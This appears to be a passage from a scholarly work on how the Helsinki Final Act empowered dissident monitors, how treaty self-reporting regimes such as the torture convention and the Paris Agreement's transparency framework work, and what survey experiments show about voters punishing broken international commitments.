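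Principle VI forbade states to intervene in each other's internal affairs, so a government could cite it against complaints under Principle VII. Most observers assumed that this defense would succeed, as LeBlanc recalls in a review of Daniel Thomas's book *The Helsinki Effect*. But the signatories had also declared the principles equal and interdependent, so Moscow could not easily insist on the one about frontiers while dismissing the one about rights. Principle VII also confirmed the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights", which later gave citizens reason to think they could monitor their own governments.

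The signatories promised to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. According to World History Commons, each country published it at home, and the main Soviet newspapers printed it in full. Soviet citizens could now quote human rights promises from *Pravda*. The Soviet leaders seem to have expected the publicity to help them. Anatoly Dobrynin, then ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had worried about the human rights provisions. The foreign minister replied that the government would remain master in its own house, and Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, looked forward to telling the public that the postwar borders were settled. Dobrynin wrote this after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so hindsight may have affected his account.

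### Who took up the promise

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents met in the Moscow flat of the Nobel peace laureate Andrei Sakharov and founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They planned to collect complaints from Soviet citizens, check them and report violations of the Final Act to the governments that had signed it. Activists set up similar groups in Ukraine and Lithuania that November, and in Georgia and Armenia early in 1977. These groups took up both individual rights and national grievances, such as restrictions on the Ukrainian language.

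Members of the US Congress were organising at almost the same time. Millicent Fenwick, a congresswoman from New Jersey, had met dissidents in the Soviet Union in August 1975 and returned wanting a body to monitor the agreement. In June 1976 Congress created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, with members from both houses and three from the executive branch. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (Bloed, 2023), a review of Sarah Snyder's book of the same name, describes how the State Department and the White House resisted because they disliked having legislators involved in foreign policy.

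In Poland, the first important group arose more from a labour dispute than from the Helsinki Final Act. After the government jailed workers who had protested against higher food prices in June 1976, intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) that September to pay for lawyers and support their families. Fifty-nine intellectuals had already cited the Final Act in a December 1975 letter opposing changes to the constitution. A second group, founded in March 1977, explicitly based itself on human rights agreements.

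Charter 77 appeared in Czechoslovakia in January 1977, after the trial of several underground rock musicians. About 240 people signed the first declaration, including former communist officials, Catholics and the playwright Václav Havel. They described it as an appeal for dialogue with the government, not a political programme. The declaration cited the Final Act and the two United Nations covenants on human rights, which Czechoslovakia had ratified and printed in its official register of laws. Because the covenants were binding, Charter 77 is not a pure test of a non-binding commitment. However, Czechoslovakia ratified them in December 1975, four months after Helsinki, so the Final Act may have helped to bring about the ratification.

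Robert Bernstein, a New York publisher, and others founded Helsinki Watch, the main private American group, in 1978 to support the monitors in the east and pressure Washington. In 1982 it helped set up the International Helsinki Federation, which linked committees in several countries. Helsinki Watch later grew into Human Rights Watch.

### From a Moscow flat to the review meetings

People with complaints, such as prisoners' wives or members of banned churches, wrote to the Moscow group or sought out one of its members. The group checked each story, typed many copies of a report and tried to get them to foreign embassies and journalists. The Helsinki Commission translated and published these reports in Washington, where diplomats could use them. Western radio stations broadcast the news back into the Soviet Union, which brought the group more complaints. According to the online encyclopedia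 Knowledge (XXG), the group compiled 195 reports in six years.

US embassies in the region also began assigning staff to keep in touch with independent thinkers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*. A memorandum by the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, shows how well the authorities understood the strategy. He reported that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to get the State Department to recognise the group and use its information at the forthcoming conference in Belgrade.

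That conference was scheduled because the Final Act required a first review meeting in 1977, and each meeting then set the place and date of the next.

| Review meeting | Dates | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | October 1977 – March 1978 | The United States raised the cases of individual prisoners. The short closing document added no human rights promises, but it set a date for Madrid. |
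| Madrid | November 1980 – September 1983 | More Western delegations criticised named cases. The states agreed to hold expert meetings on human rights and on human contacts. |
| Vienna | November 1986 – January 1989 | Any state could now ask another about a human rights case and raise it with all the rest. The states agreed to three human rights conferences, the last in Moscow in 1991. |

Review meetings gave the groups a deadline and an audience. In an ordinary month, a report from Moscow might have led to one newspaper story, but before a review meeting it could help a delegation prepare its speeches. Polish activists compiled a report on their country specifically for the Madrid meeting. Bloed, who helped to found the Netherlands Helsinki Committee, thinks the groups strongly influenced Western governments because they knew about abuses that official agencies were unaware of. Like Snyder,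 he calls them "the 36th player" beside the 35 states.

The meetings may also have affected when the Soviet authorities acted. They arrested Orlov in February 1977 but did not try him until May 1978, two months after Belgrade had ended. In a paper of 1 April 1978, published by the Bukovsky Archive, the KGB recommended delaying the trials of Orlov and three other activists until a "politically suitable time". The paper shows that officials considered how a trial would look abroad, but it does not prove that Belgrade caused the earlier delay, because the KGB wrote it after the meeting closed. Orlov spent those months in prison and was still convicted.

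### What it cost the monitors

The KGB had decided how to respond before the Moscow group existed. In December 1975 Andropov told the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners, and that the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment", which meant warnings and intimidation, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities must keep jailing dissidents despite foreign attention. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) reproduces his report and later KGB papers on the group.

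For several months the KGB mostly watched the group. *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, a record in the Bukovsky Archive, shows that in January 1977 the KGB proposed measures to stop the group and its branches in Ukraine and Lithuania, and that the party leadership adopted a resolution on the subject. Arrests began within weeks. Orlov received seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Alexander Ginzburg, who had run a fund for prisoners' families, received eight years, and Anatoly Shcharansky, who campaigned for Jewish emigration, received thirteen.

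The Ukrainian group suffered the most. The authorities imprisoned most of its members, and four of them died in custody in 1984 and 1985. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still in the country and out of prison, and they announced that the group would stop work. Governments elsewhere in the bloc also punished activists. In Czechoslovakia, the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations, and in 1979 a court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison.

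In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Ten years after Helsinki, then, the Soviet Union's treatment of political dissent complied no better with Principle VII, and it had sent more people to camps for trying to make it comply. Anyone who credits the Final Act with changing Soviet behaviour has to explain why the change took more than a decade.

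### Thomas's causal claim

The best-known argument for the Final Act's influence comes from the political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*. He claims that its human rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communism. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Western European governments insisted on human rights, and Moscow accepted them as the price of recognition for its borders.
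2. The agreement gave opposition groups a common platform, although they often wanted different things.
3. The groups and their Western allies made human rights a regular subject of East–West relations.
4. Communist governments that wanted trade and respect from the West found repression more costly, and the independent groups that survived weakened the party's monopoly on public life.
5. The loss of that monopoly helped to bring about the largely peaceful changes of 1989.

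The record of the negotiations supports Thomas on why human rights entered the agreement. The agreement also clearly gave activists a common platform, since they named their groups after it and organised their reports around its provisions. In Czechoslovakia, this platform let a former communist minister and a Catholic priest sign the same document without agreeing on what should replace the regime. There is also good evidence that diplomacy changed. Kissinger had dismissed the agreement in 1974, but by late 1977 the American delegation at Belgrade was raising individual cases.

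The evidence that repression became more damaging to governments is mixed. Poland needed Western loans, and in July 1977, as the Belgrade talks were beginning, it released the imprisoned workers and KOR activists. Polish protesters were also demanding their release, so the approaching conference was at most one reason. The Soviet Union depended less on Western credit and kept arresting people. Nobody can observe how the events of 1989 would have gone without the Final Act, so Thomas has to argue from the sequence of events and from what participants said.

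He had earlier set out the case in *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*, a chapter in the book that introduced the spiral model. The case fits the model awkwardly because governments in the model formally accept a norm after years of pressure, while the Soviet bloc accepted this one on paper before most of the network existed. Brezhnev probably thought he was making a minor concession, but activists built their organisations around it.

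### Snyder's account of the network

Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) emphasises the people who used the agreement more than the norms themselves. In her account, monitors in Moscow gathered evidence that sympathisers abroad could use. Members of Congress, diplomats and private groups then persuaded Western leaders to make compliance with the Final Act a condition of better relations. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations when he took power in 1985, and he faced a consistent demand for compliance. Snyder credits the network with helping to bring about organised dissent in Eastern Europe, freedom of movement for East Germans and better human rights practices in the Soviet Union.

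This account explains the delay. For ten years the activists changed Western policy but had little effect on Soviet policy, until a Soviet leader wanted something that the West could withhold. The first concessions fit this account. In October 1986 the Soviet government released Orlov and sent him to the United States, as part of a deal that settled a spy scandal and cleared the way for a summit with President Reagan. It ended Sakharov's exile that December, a month after the Vienna meeting opened, and released about 140 political prisoners early in 1987. Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow group, had died in prison in December, before these releases, after a long hunger strike for the freeing of political prisoners.

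Bloed finds Snyder convincing on the whole but thinks she slightly overestimates the groups' effect on Gorbachev. At Vienna, the Soviet delegation unexpectedly proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Snyder suggests that the activists influenced this proposal directly or indirectly, and part of her evidence is that the Soviets invited Helsinki Watch and the Helsinki Commission to Moscow. Bloed replies that the Soviets were courting these groups to win Western support for a very controversial proposal. Activists disagreed about whether the proposal was a trick.

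Bloed's objection makes the invitation much weaker evidence that the network changed what Soviet leaders wanted, but stronger evidence that it had real influence in the West. The network must have had that influence if the Soviet government thought that winning over Helsinki Watch would help it win over Western governments.

### Other explanations for 1989

Economic decline is the most obvious rival explanation. Soviet growth had slowed badly by the early 1980s, oil prices collapsed in 1986 and several Eastern European governments owed large sums to Western lenders. Decline helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms and improve relations with the West, but not why he freed dissidents or allowed competitive elections, since a poor dictatorship can refuse to do either for decades. *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2011) points out that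 when he took office nobody thought the country's problems would soon threaten its survival. Almost none of the dissidents foresaw the collapse either, so the article counts equally against the view that the Helsinki groups had visibly undermined the regime by then.

Gorbachev's own choices are harder to discount. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 he kept them in their barracks. Snyder acknowledges that the new leaders had decided for themselves that the country could not develop without a change in human rights policy. Activists may still have influenced their thinking. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that the figures in Andropov's 1975 report astonished him. But he learned them from the KGB, months before the Moscow group existed. Thomas Blanton, in *The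 End of the Cold War*, warns against "retrospective determinism", the habit of treating what happened as bound to happen. His warning applies to explanations based on the Final Act as much as to those based on the economy.

Dissent in the Soviet bloc was older than the Final Act. Soviet activists had circulated an underground human rights bulletin since 1968, and Sakharov had helped to found a human rights committee in 1970. Polish workers had rioted over food prices that same year. The Solidarity trade union, which had around ten million members by 1981, grew out of strikes and drew strength from the Catholic Church. The Helsinki groups did not create the opposition, but they gave existing activists a new method and a larger audience.

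A comparison of countries supports the same conclusion. Few independent groups survived in Romania and Bulgaria before the late 1980s, although both had signed the same text as Poland and Czechoslovakia. Albania refused to sign in 1975, and its communist government fell soon after the others. Signing therefore did not guarantee a dissident movement, and communism could fall without it. Albania is only weak evidence for the second point, because Albanians had already watched the neighbouring regimes collapse.

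The case is strongest on how the Final Act helped people who were already willing to act. It gave them a published standard that their government had endorsed and dates on which foreign diplomats would want their evidence. In Dai's terms, it improved information but gave them almost no leverage at home, so the leverage had to come from Western governments. Western pressure achieved little restraint under Brezhnev, but under Gorbachev it probably made the release of prisoners and the easing of travel come sooner and go further. The Final Act also plausibly contributed to the fall of communism in Poland and Czechoslovakia, where former KOR and Charter 77 activists negotiated the handover of power in 1989, but nobody can say how much.

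Soviet courts reversed their position only after the politics had changed. In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled Orlov's conviction. It held that in his letters he had criticised officials for failing to comply with international human rights agreements, and that this was not anti-Soviet agitation. By then he had served seven years in a labour camp and more than two in exile.

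## Reporting duties as a source of information for domestic enforcers

The Moscow Helsinki Group had to find its own way to get evidence to foreign diplomats because the Final Act gave citizens no official channel. The main United Nations human rights treaties provide one by requiring member governments to report regularly on how they are carrying out the treaty and having a committee of independent experts examine each report alongside evidence from others. Governments also report on themselves under most other major agreements, including the Paris Agreement, and some AI developers do so under voluntary schemes. These reports help enforce a commitment only if people at home can use them.

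### The reporting cycle of a human rights treaty

The Convention Against Torture has a typical cycle:

1. **State report.** The government reports within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. It describes its laws, the complaints of torture it has received and what investigators and prosecutors did about them. Argentina's 2002 report, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome.
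2. **Shadow reports.** Independent groups send the committee their own accounts, which add to the government's report or contradict it. Many countries also have an official human rights institution that can send one.
3. **Public questioning.** Government representatives appear before the committee, whose members question them, often using facts from the shadow reports.
4. **Concluding observations.** The committee publishes its findings and recommends reforms. Its recommendations do not bind the government.
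5. **Use at home.** Journalists can report the criticism, legislators can ask ministers about it and lawyers can cite it in court, as lawyers in Israel could after the committee's 1997 finding on interrogation.

The government's next report should then explain what it has done about the recommendations.

### Why a flattering report can still help

A government reporting on itself has a reason to leave out the worst. Creamer and Simmons (2019) argue in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* that the reporting process can have an effect even when the report is evasive or inaccurate, because it gives other people an occasion to challenge the government's account.

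Suppose a government reports that every detainee sees a lawyer within 24 hours. The bar association asks its members and finds that 120 of their last 200 detained clients waited longer. The association now has an official claim to disprove and a date on which experts will question the government about it, whereas a minister could have dismissed a complaint about one client as an exception. The experts are also harder to dismiss as hostile than a campaign group is. Because a review happens only every few years, it may attract more attention than a steady flow of criticism.

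People also learn from the review what the treaty means. In 2006 the committee told the United States that torture included acts causing severe mental suffering, however long it lasted. The American government had maintained that mental suffering counted only if it amounted to "prolonged mental harm". This kind of information matters more in Simmons's theory than in Dai's.

How much people learn from these reports depends on the government. Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies were about as likely to report as democracies but often whitewashed their records, while democracies generally admitted more shortcomings. New democracies were much less likely to report, but the reports they did submit tended to be very good. Creamer and Simmons think these governments wait until they are ready to face the political consequences, because active groups at home will scrutinise what they write.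 If so, reports are often missing in the transitional countries where Simmons expects treaties to help most.

### Four ways reporting might change behaviour

In their wider work on human rights treaties, Creamer and Simmons identify four mechanisms. The first is elite socialisation, in which officials come to accept a treaty's standards by repeatedly discussing their record with experts. Committee session records provide some evidence for this, since members often praise progress as well as criticise failures, which may make officials more willing to listen. However, polite exchanges in these sessions do not show that officials changed their views.

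States can learn from the reporting process. Civil servants have to collect figures for the report, which can reveal gaps in the law or in police training, and the committee that reviews the report suggests remedies. Creamer and Simmons scored the quality of state reports and found that feedback from the committee led to more responsive reports later.

Domestic mobilisation is the mechanism closest to Dai's argument. Creamer and Simmons counted the shadow reports for 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014 and found that the committee typically received more than five for each state report, many from global organisations such as Amnesty International. Press coverage and legislative debates in Latin America also suggested that newspapers and legislators paid attention to the reviews. They chose the region because it had active civic groups, fairly democratic institutions and a reasonably free press,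 so the evidence from there shows what can happen in favourable conditions.

The fourth mechanism is law development, in which committees gradually work out what a treaty's general words require. Judges and legislators can use these interpretations, such as the 2006 statement on mental suffering. Some judges cite the committees in their rulings, but they might have ruled the same way without doing so.

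Only some of this is domestic enforcement. If reporting works mainly because civil servants learn how to run better prisons, that supports the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes more than the idea that governments fear a penalty at home.

### The results for torture and women's rights

Creamer and Simmons used data on 154 members of the torture convention between 1988 and 2014 to test the overall effect of reporting. They needed an unusual method because a country's human rights record in one year may reflect an earlier review and may also affect whether the government reports the next year. A standard model that holds the record constant removes part of the earlier review's effect, but leaving the record out ignores a reason for reporting.

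The researchers therefore estimated how likely each country was to go through a review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, human rights record and past reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose actual review status was unlikely. In a simplified version, a reviewed country that had a 20 per cent chance of review counts five times, while one that had an 80 per cent chance counts 1.25 times. This should make reviewed and unreviewed countries comparable on everything the researchers measured.

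They measured human rights practice with Fariss's corrected scores, on which higher numbers are better and one unit is a standard deviation. Each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score 0.235 higher two years later. The separate effect of going through a review in a particular year was only 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and lost significance in some other versions of the model. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the leadership of the army and police.

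Any improvement is therefore likely to be slow. A government that reported on time would submit its third report about nine years after joining. Even if the committee reviewed it immediately, the result would be measured two years later, in about the eleventh year. By 2014, only 53 of the 154 states had completed three or more reviews. Creamer and Simmons argue that repetition matters because the committee's recommendations become more specific each time and because governments find it harder to abandon a promise they have repeated.

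Their separate research on the women's convention also linked repeated reviews with improvements in women's rights. This makes the torture result more credible, because the dispute over Fariss's corrections affects the torture result but not the women's rights result. Fariss's scores also cover killings and disappearances, so the estimate of 0.235 is better evidence about state violence in general than about torture in police cells.

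Governments that are willing to reduce torture may also report more. Creamer and Simmons did not find that states with better records were more likely to report. The states that had never reported by 2014 started out with better scores than those that reported often, and then fell behind. This rules out the simplest selection effect, but a government that has just decided to reform its police may both report more and torture less. They allowed for several signs of willingness, such as whether the state let individuals complain to the committee, but nobody can directly measure how determined a government is to reform.

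They also calculated that the estimate would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level if reviewed countries were better by about 0.1 of a unit for reasons not included in the model. That difference is less than half the estimated effect, so governments that were already willing to change could plausibly account for much of the finding.

Many governments do not report on time, if at all. At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 members had never submitted their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had at least one later report overdue, so about 38 per cent of members were behind. The committee has started to review some countries without a report, which stops a government from avoiding questions by not writing one. Shadow reports probably matter most in these cases, because the committee has no official account to examine.

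### The Paris Agreement's transparency framework

The Paris Agreement relies on reporting even more than the torture convention does, because each government sets its own climate target. Governments must submit a biennial transparency report with an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions and an account of progress towards their target. Developed countries must also report the money and other support they give to poorer ones. The reports also cover policies, the effects of climate change and plans for adapting to it, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*.

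Technical experts then review the report, but under rules adopted in 2018 they may not make political judgements or assess whether a country's target, domestic policies or financial support are adequate. They also may not question a developing country's decision to use the easier reporting rules available to it. For instance, a reviewer can point out that an inventory omits methane from landfills, but cannot say that a 20 per cent cut is too small.

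Other governments can ask questions at a later stage. In June 2026, 37 countries presented their first reports in Bonn, and 25 parties asked them 148 questions, an average of four per country, according to *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), an article by the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC). The process has no formal place for shadow reports, but independent groups such as Climate Action Tracker publish their own ratings and can say that a target is too weak.

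The first Biennial Transparency Reports were due on 31 December 2024, and about 90 countries met the deadline. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 by 27 February 2025. The countries that had reported by mid-April produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

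By 10 July 2026, 105 of the 119 Paris Agreement parties with a firm duty to report had submitted everything required, according to UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026). Another 28 reports had come from the least developed countries and small island states, which can choose whether to report. This record is better than the torture convention's, but it covers only the first round of reports. The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

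The United States submitted its first report under the Paris Agreement before President Trump began to withdraw the country from it in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later, so the United States does not have to submit a second report. In April 2025 his administration failed to send the annual emissions inventory required by the older United Nations climate convention. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the inventory through a request under domestic freedom of information law and published it.

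The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, but UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases over missing targets and reports. Between early October 2025 and late March 2026 it received 75 new targets and 13 of the missing mandatory reports. Its letters may have helped, but the annual climate summit in November 2025 also gave governments a reason to submit.

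By July 2026, 12 governments with a target or report outstanding had not answered any of the committee's letters. The committee's members could not agree on whether to name them and postponed the question to their September meeting. The United Nations website shows which reports are missing, but not which governments have left the letters unanswered. Campaigners in those 12 countries would probably find it useful to know that their government had not replied.

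Many people who work on climate policy nevertheless expect publicity to have an effect. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for the annual climate summits. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent supported using the transparency framework to compare countries' efforts to cut emissions, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate performance.

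These are expectations that respondents gave before the first reports were due, not measured effects. People who have spent years on climate negotiations may also overestimate what the negotiations achieve. The differences between countries are more informative. Respondents who thought shaming would work best tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, ambitious targets and a public worried about climate change. If they are right, transparency mainly helps hold willing governments to their targets and does much less where the public has little power.

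Respondents wanted scientists and neutral international organisations to do the naming and shaming. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, said that such organisations exist to get countries to cooperate and are poorly suited to condemning them. She said campaign groups and the media name and shame more effectively. Official reviewers can still provide the figures these groups need.

### What makes a report usable

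Domestic groups can make the most use of a report when the government's commitment has a measurable target and a fixed date, and the reported figures are comparable and independently checked. A measurable target lets people outside the government tell whether it has kept its promise. A government that promised to cut emissions by 40 per cent and has cut them by 25 is 15 percentage points short, but one that promised to "promote clean growth" can describe almost any result as progress. Compliance with the absolute prohibition of torture is hard to measure because nobody can count all the cases, but the UN Committee against Torture's more specific recommendations, such as making torture a separate crime, are easier to check.

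The target also needs a deadline, because without one the government can always say it is still working towards the target. Reporting dates matter too, because groups can then plan when to have their evidence ready, as they could with the Helsinki review meetings. But if a government submits its report two years late, an election may pass before voters see the figures.

Comparable figures let people measure a government against its own past and its neighbours. The Paris reports use common methods for counting emissions, but countries set different kinds of targets. If a country promises to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 30 per cent and its economy grows by 60 per cent, it can keep its promise while its total emissions rise by 12 per cent (1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12). A journalist who compares only the headline targets might think this country was doing as much as one that had cut its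 total emissions by 30 per cent.

Independent checking matters because governments produce the figures they report. The European acid rain agreement lacked such checking. Under the Paris Agreement, experts had completed 84 reviews by July 2026, and more than a third of the countries that had reported were still waiting for one. Until a country's review is complete, a group that wants to challenge its government's figures has to find its own experts.

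## Whether voters punish broken international commitments

Accurate figures put pressure on a government only if people act on them, as voters do in Dai's model. Political scientists use the term audience cost for the domestic support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment, beyond any loss from the policy itself. If a president promises to cut emissions and then does nothing, voters who wanted the cuts will be disappointed, but they would have been disappointed without the promise too. The audience cost is only the additional support he loses because he had made the promise.

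### How an experiment isolates the promise

Election results and opinion polls are a poor measure of audience costs because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for breaking a promise will usually keep it. The broken promises that researchers can observe are therefore mostly ones that leaders expected to get away with.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Each respondent is randomly assigned one of two versions of a story. Both end with the same policy, but only one includes a prior commitment. Suppose 40 per cent approve of a president who promises nothing and leaves emissions unchanged, while 25 per cent approve of one who promises a cut and leaves them unchanged. The audience cost is the difference, 15 points. Comparing the second president with one who kept the promise would give a larger difference, but part of it would come from people who simply like lower emissions.

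Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using a survey experiment about military threats. Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and in the other he threatened to push the invaders back but then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty grew as the president escalated further before backing down, and was especially clear among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people disapproved because they cared about the reputation of the country or its leader.

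An audience cost can be too small to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support he loses by going to war. If backing down loses a president 16 points and fighting would lose him 25, he still has a political reason to back down. Similarly, a leader has a political reason to break a treaty if keeping it means raising fuel prices and the increase would lose him more support than breaking the treaty.

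Tomz's comparison also combines two possible complaints, one about the threat itself and one about the failure to carry it out. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated these as "belligerence costs" and "inconsistency costs". Only inconsistency costs have an obvious equivalent for most treaties, because few voters find a promise to cut emissions as alarming as a threat of war.

### Promises compared with policies

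Voters may care much more about a government's policy than about whether it breaks an international commitment. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested this with an experiment on trade. Breaking an international agreement mattered mainly to people without firm views on trade policy, and those with firm views cared little about it.

A steelworker who wants a tariff is unlikely to change his mind because the tariff breaks an agreement. The people most likely to penalise the government for breaking its word are those who care least about the subject, and they are probably also the least likely to base their vote on it. This limits how far voters can enforce the agreement, but these voters could still matter if there are many of them and an opposition party reminds them of the promise.

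Experiments on torture have produced conflicting results about whether law changes public opinion. Geoffrey Wallace (2013), like Simmons in her experiment in the United States and Colombia, found that international law reduced Americans' support for torture. But Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) found that a bare majority of Americans who read no legal argument supported torture, and that arguments from international or constitutional law did not significantly reduce this support. Simmons's unrepresentative sample may explain why she found an effect while Chilton and Versteeg found no significant one, but it does not explain Wallace's result.

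In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton found qualified support for the idea that public opinion encourages democracies to comply with the laws of war when people expect the enemy to do the same. If so, voters seem to reinforce reciprocity between armies and may do little to replace it where it is missing.

### What a climate pledge adds

The Paris Agreement is a good test of whether a promise matters when breaking it carries no formal penalty. For *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz surveyed 2,230 Americans in late 2018 about two imagined futures. In one, the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent within ten years. In the other, it announced that it would not join and made no pledge.

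Respondents then chose between pairs of policies. A 25 per cent cut would cost the average household $32 a month, a 10 per cent cut would cost $10, and doing nothing would cost nothing. Another 1,248 people read that the government had instead pledged a cut of 10 or 30 per cent. The table shows the percentage who preferred the first policy in each pair.

| Choice | No pledge | Pledge of 10% | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 30% |
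|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over no action | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| 10% cut over no action | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The 25 per cent pledge made the biggest difference when people chose between the full cut and the cheaper, partial one. Support for the full cut rose by 29 points, to a clear majority. The pledge had almost no effect on the choice between a 10 per cent cut and no action, because both would have broken it.

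A low target can weaken domestic pressure for emissions cuts, which is a problem for pledge and review. After a pledge of only 10 per cent, fewer people wanted a 25 per cent cut than when there was no pledge, because a 10 per cent cut was enough to keep the government's word. Pledging too much carries a different risk. A 25 per cent cut was less popular after a pledge of 30 per cent than after a pledge of 25 per cent, because it fell short of the target. Elections may also influence which target leaders choose. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) uses a formal model to study how electoral competition affects leaders' climate pledges.

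The pledge increased support for cuts among supporters of both parties. Republican support for a 25 per cent cut over no action rose from 46 to 66 per cent, and Democratic support rose from 76 to 86 per cent. But the pledge did not produce a majority for the full cut when the cost was high. At $64 a month, it raised support for the full cut over the 10 per cent cut from 27 to 63 per cent. At $128 a month, support rose from 19 to only 45 per cent.

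These effects are probably larger than those a real pledge would produce. Respondents read which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it, a reminder that voters do not always get. In the other version, the government had publicly refused to join, so the experiment compared a pledge with a refusal rather than with silence. Some respondents may have taken the refusal as a sign that climate policy was less urgent. People who prefer the policy that keeps a promise will also not necessarily turn against a president who breaks it.

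A pledge may also influence people in other countries. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports experiments in ten major emitting countries in which a government's pledge increased support abroad for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. A government that promises to act only if others do may therefore give campaigners in other countries little help.

### When foreign governments criticise

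Voters may hear about a broken commitment because other governments criticize it. An experiment can add or remove this criticism and leave everything else unchanged, which research on real cases of naming and shaming cannot do. Tingley and Tomz (2022) ran four such experiments on the Paris Agreement with American adults in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*.

The first experiment in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support* had 2,884 participants according to the article, or 2,945 according to its appendix. All participants read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. In the scenarios, the government then passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that would deliver the full 25 per cent. Half the scenarios added that many countries said the United States should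 be ashamed of itself. Participants then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall.

| Government action | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, a government gained little approval by keeping its promise in full rather than in part. A 5 per cent cut, a fifth of what it had promised, raised approval by 47 points compared with no action. The full 25 per cent cut added only 9 more.

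Foreign criticism made the partial cut much less popular. If foreign governments criticise the United States only when it breaks its pledge, 42 per cent approve of the partial cut and 73 per cent approve of the full one. Tingley and Tomz estimate the gain from full compliance at about 30 points, roughly three times the gain without criticism.

The researchers expected criticism of partial compliance to work best because people have mixed feelings about it. Most participants already disapproved of a government that did nothing, so criticism added little. A government that had kept its promise was easier to defend. Foreign criticism may therefore be most useful against governments that do just enough to look respectable. Domestic groups often find such governments hard to expose.

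The experiment does not show how much of the effect depended on the promise. In every version, the United States had made a pledge, and the critics complained both that it was doing "so little" and that it had violated its promises. Criticism of a country that had never joined the agreement might have had nearly as large an effect.

In the second experiment, the government admitted that its critics were right, apologised and said it would work to reduce emissions in future. With this reply, the damage to approval of the 5 per cent cut was 8 points instead of 22. A government can therefore, at least for a while, recover much of its lost support by making another promise. Tingley and Tomz did not test whether the apology would still work if the government again failed to act.

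In the third experiment, the government replied that other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. Defiance was less effective on average, reducing the damage only from 22 points to 16, but the results differed widely by party. According to the appendix, defiance shrank the effect of criticism from 14 points to 4 among Republicans and from 24 to 9 among independents, but made Democrats angrier. A president who depends on Republican votes could therefore attack the critics and lose almost none of those voters' support.

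Unanswered criticism reduced approval of the partial cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. If critics spared a government that kept its pledge, full compliance would raise approval by 32 points among Democrats, 35 among independents and 22 among Republicans. These results do not suggest that foreign criticism automatically makes people rally round their government. There was a small sign of this reaction among Republicans, whose approval rose by 5 points when foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise, while Democratic approval fell by 9.

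The fourth experiment, in January 2021, tested whether the source of criticism mattered. Criticism lowered approval of the 5 per cent cut by 13 to 19 points, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. This differs from Terman and Voeten's finding that governments were more likely to accept human rights criticism from their partners, perhaps because voters and diplomats respond to different things. This time, however, the criticism had no effect on Republicans. Tingley and Tomz do not know why, but the result is a reason not to treat the 2018 figures as a fixed feature of American opinion.

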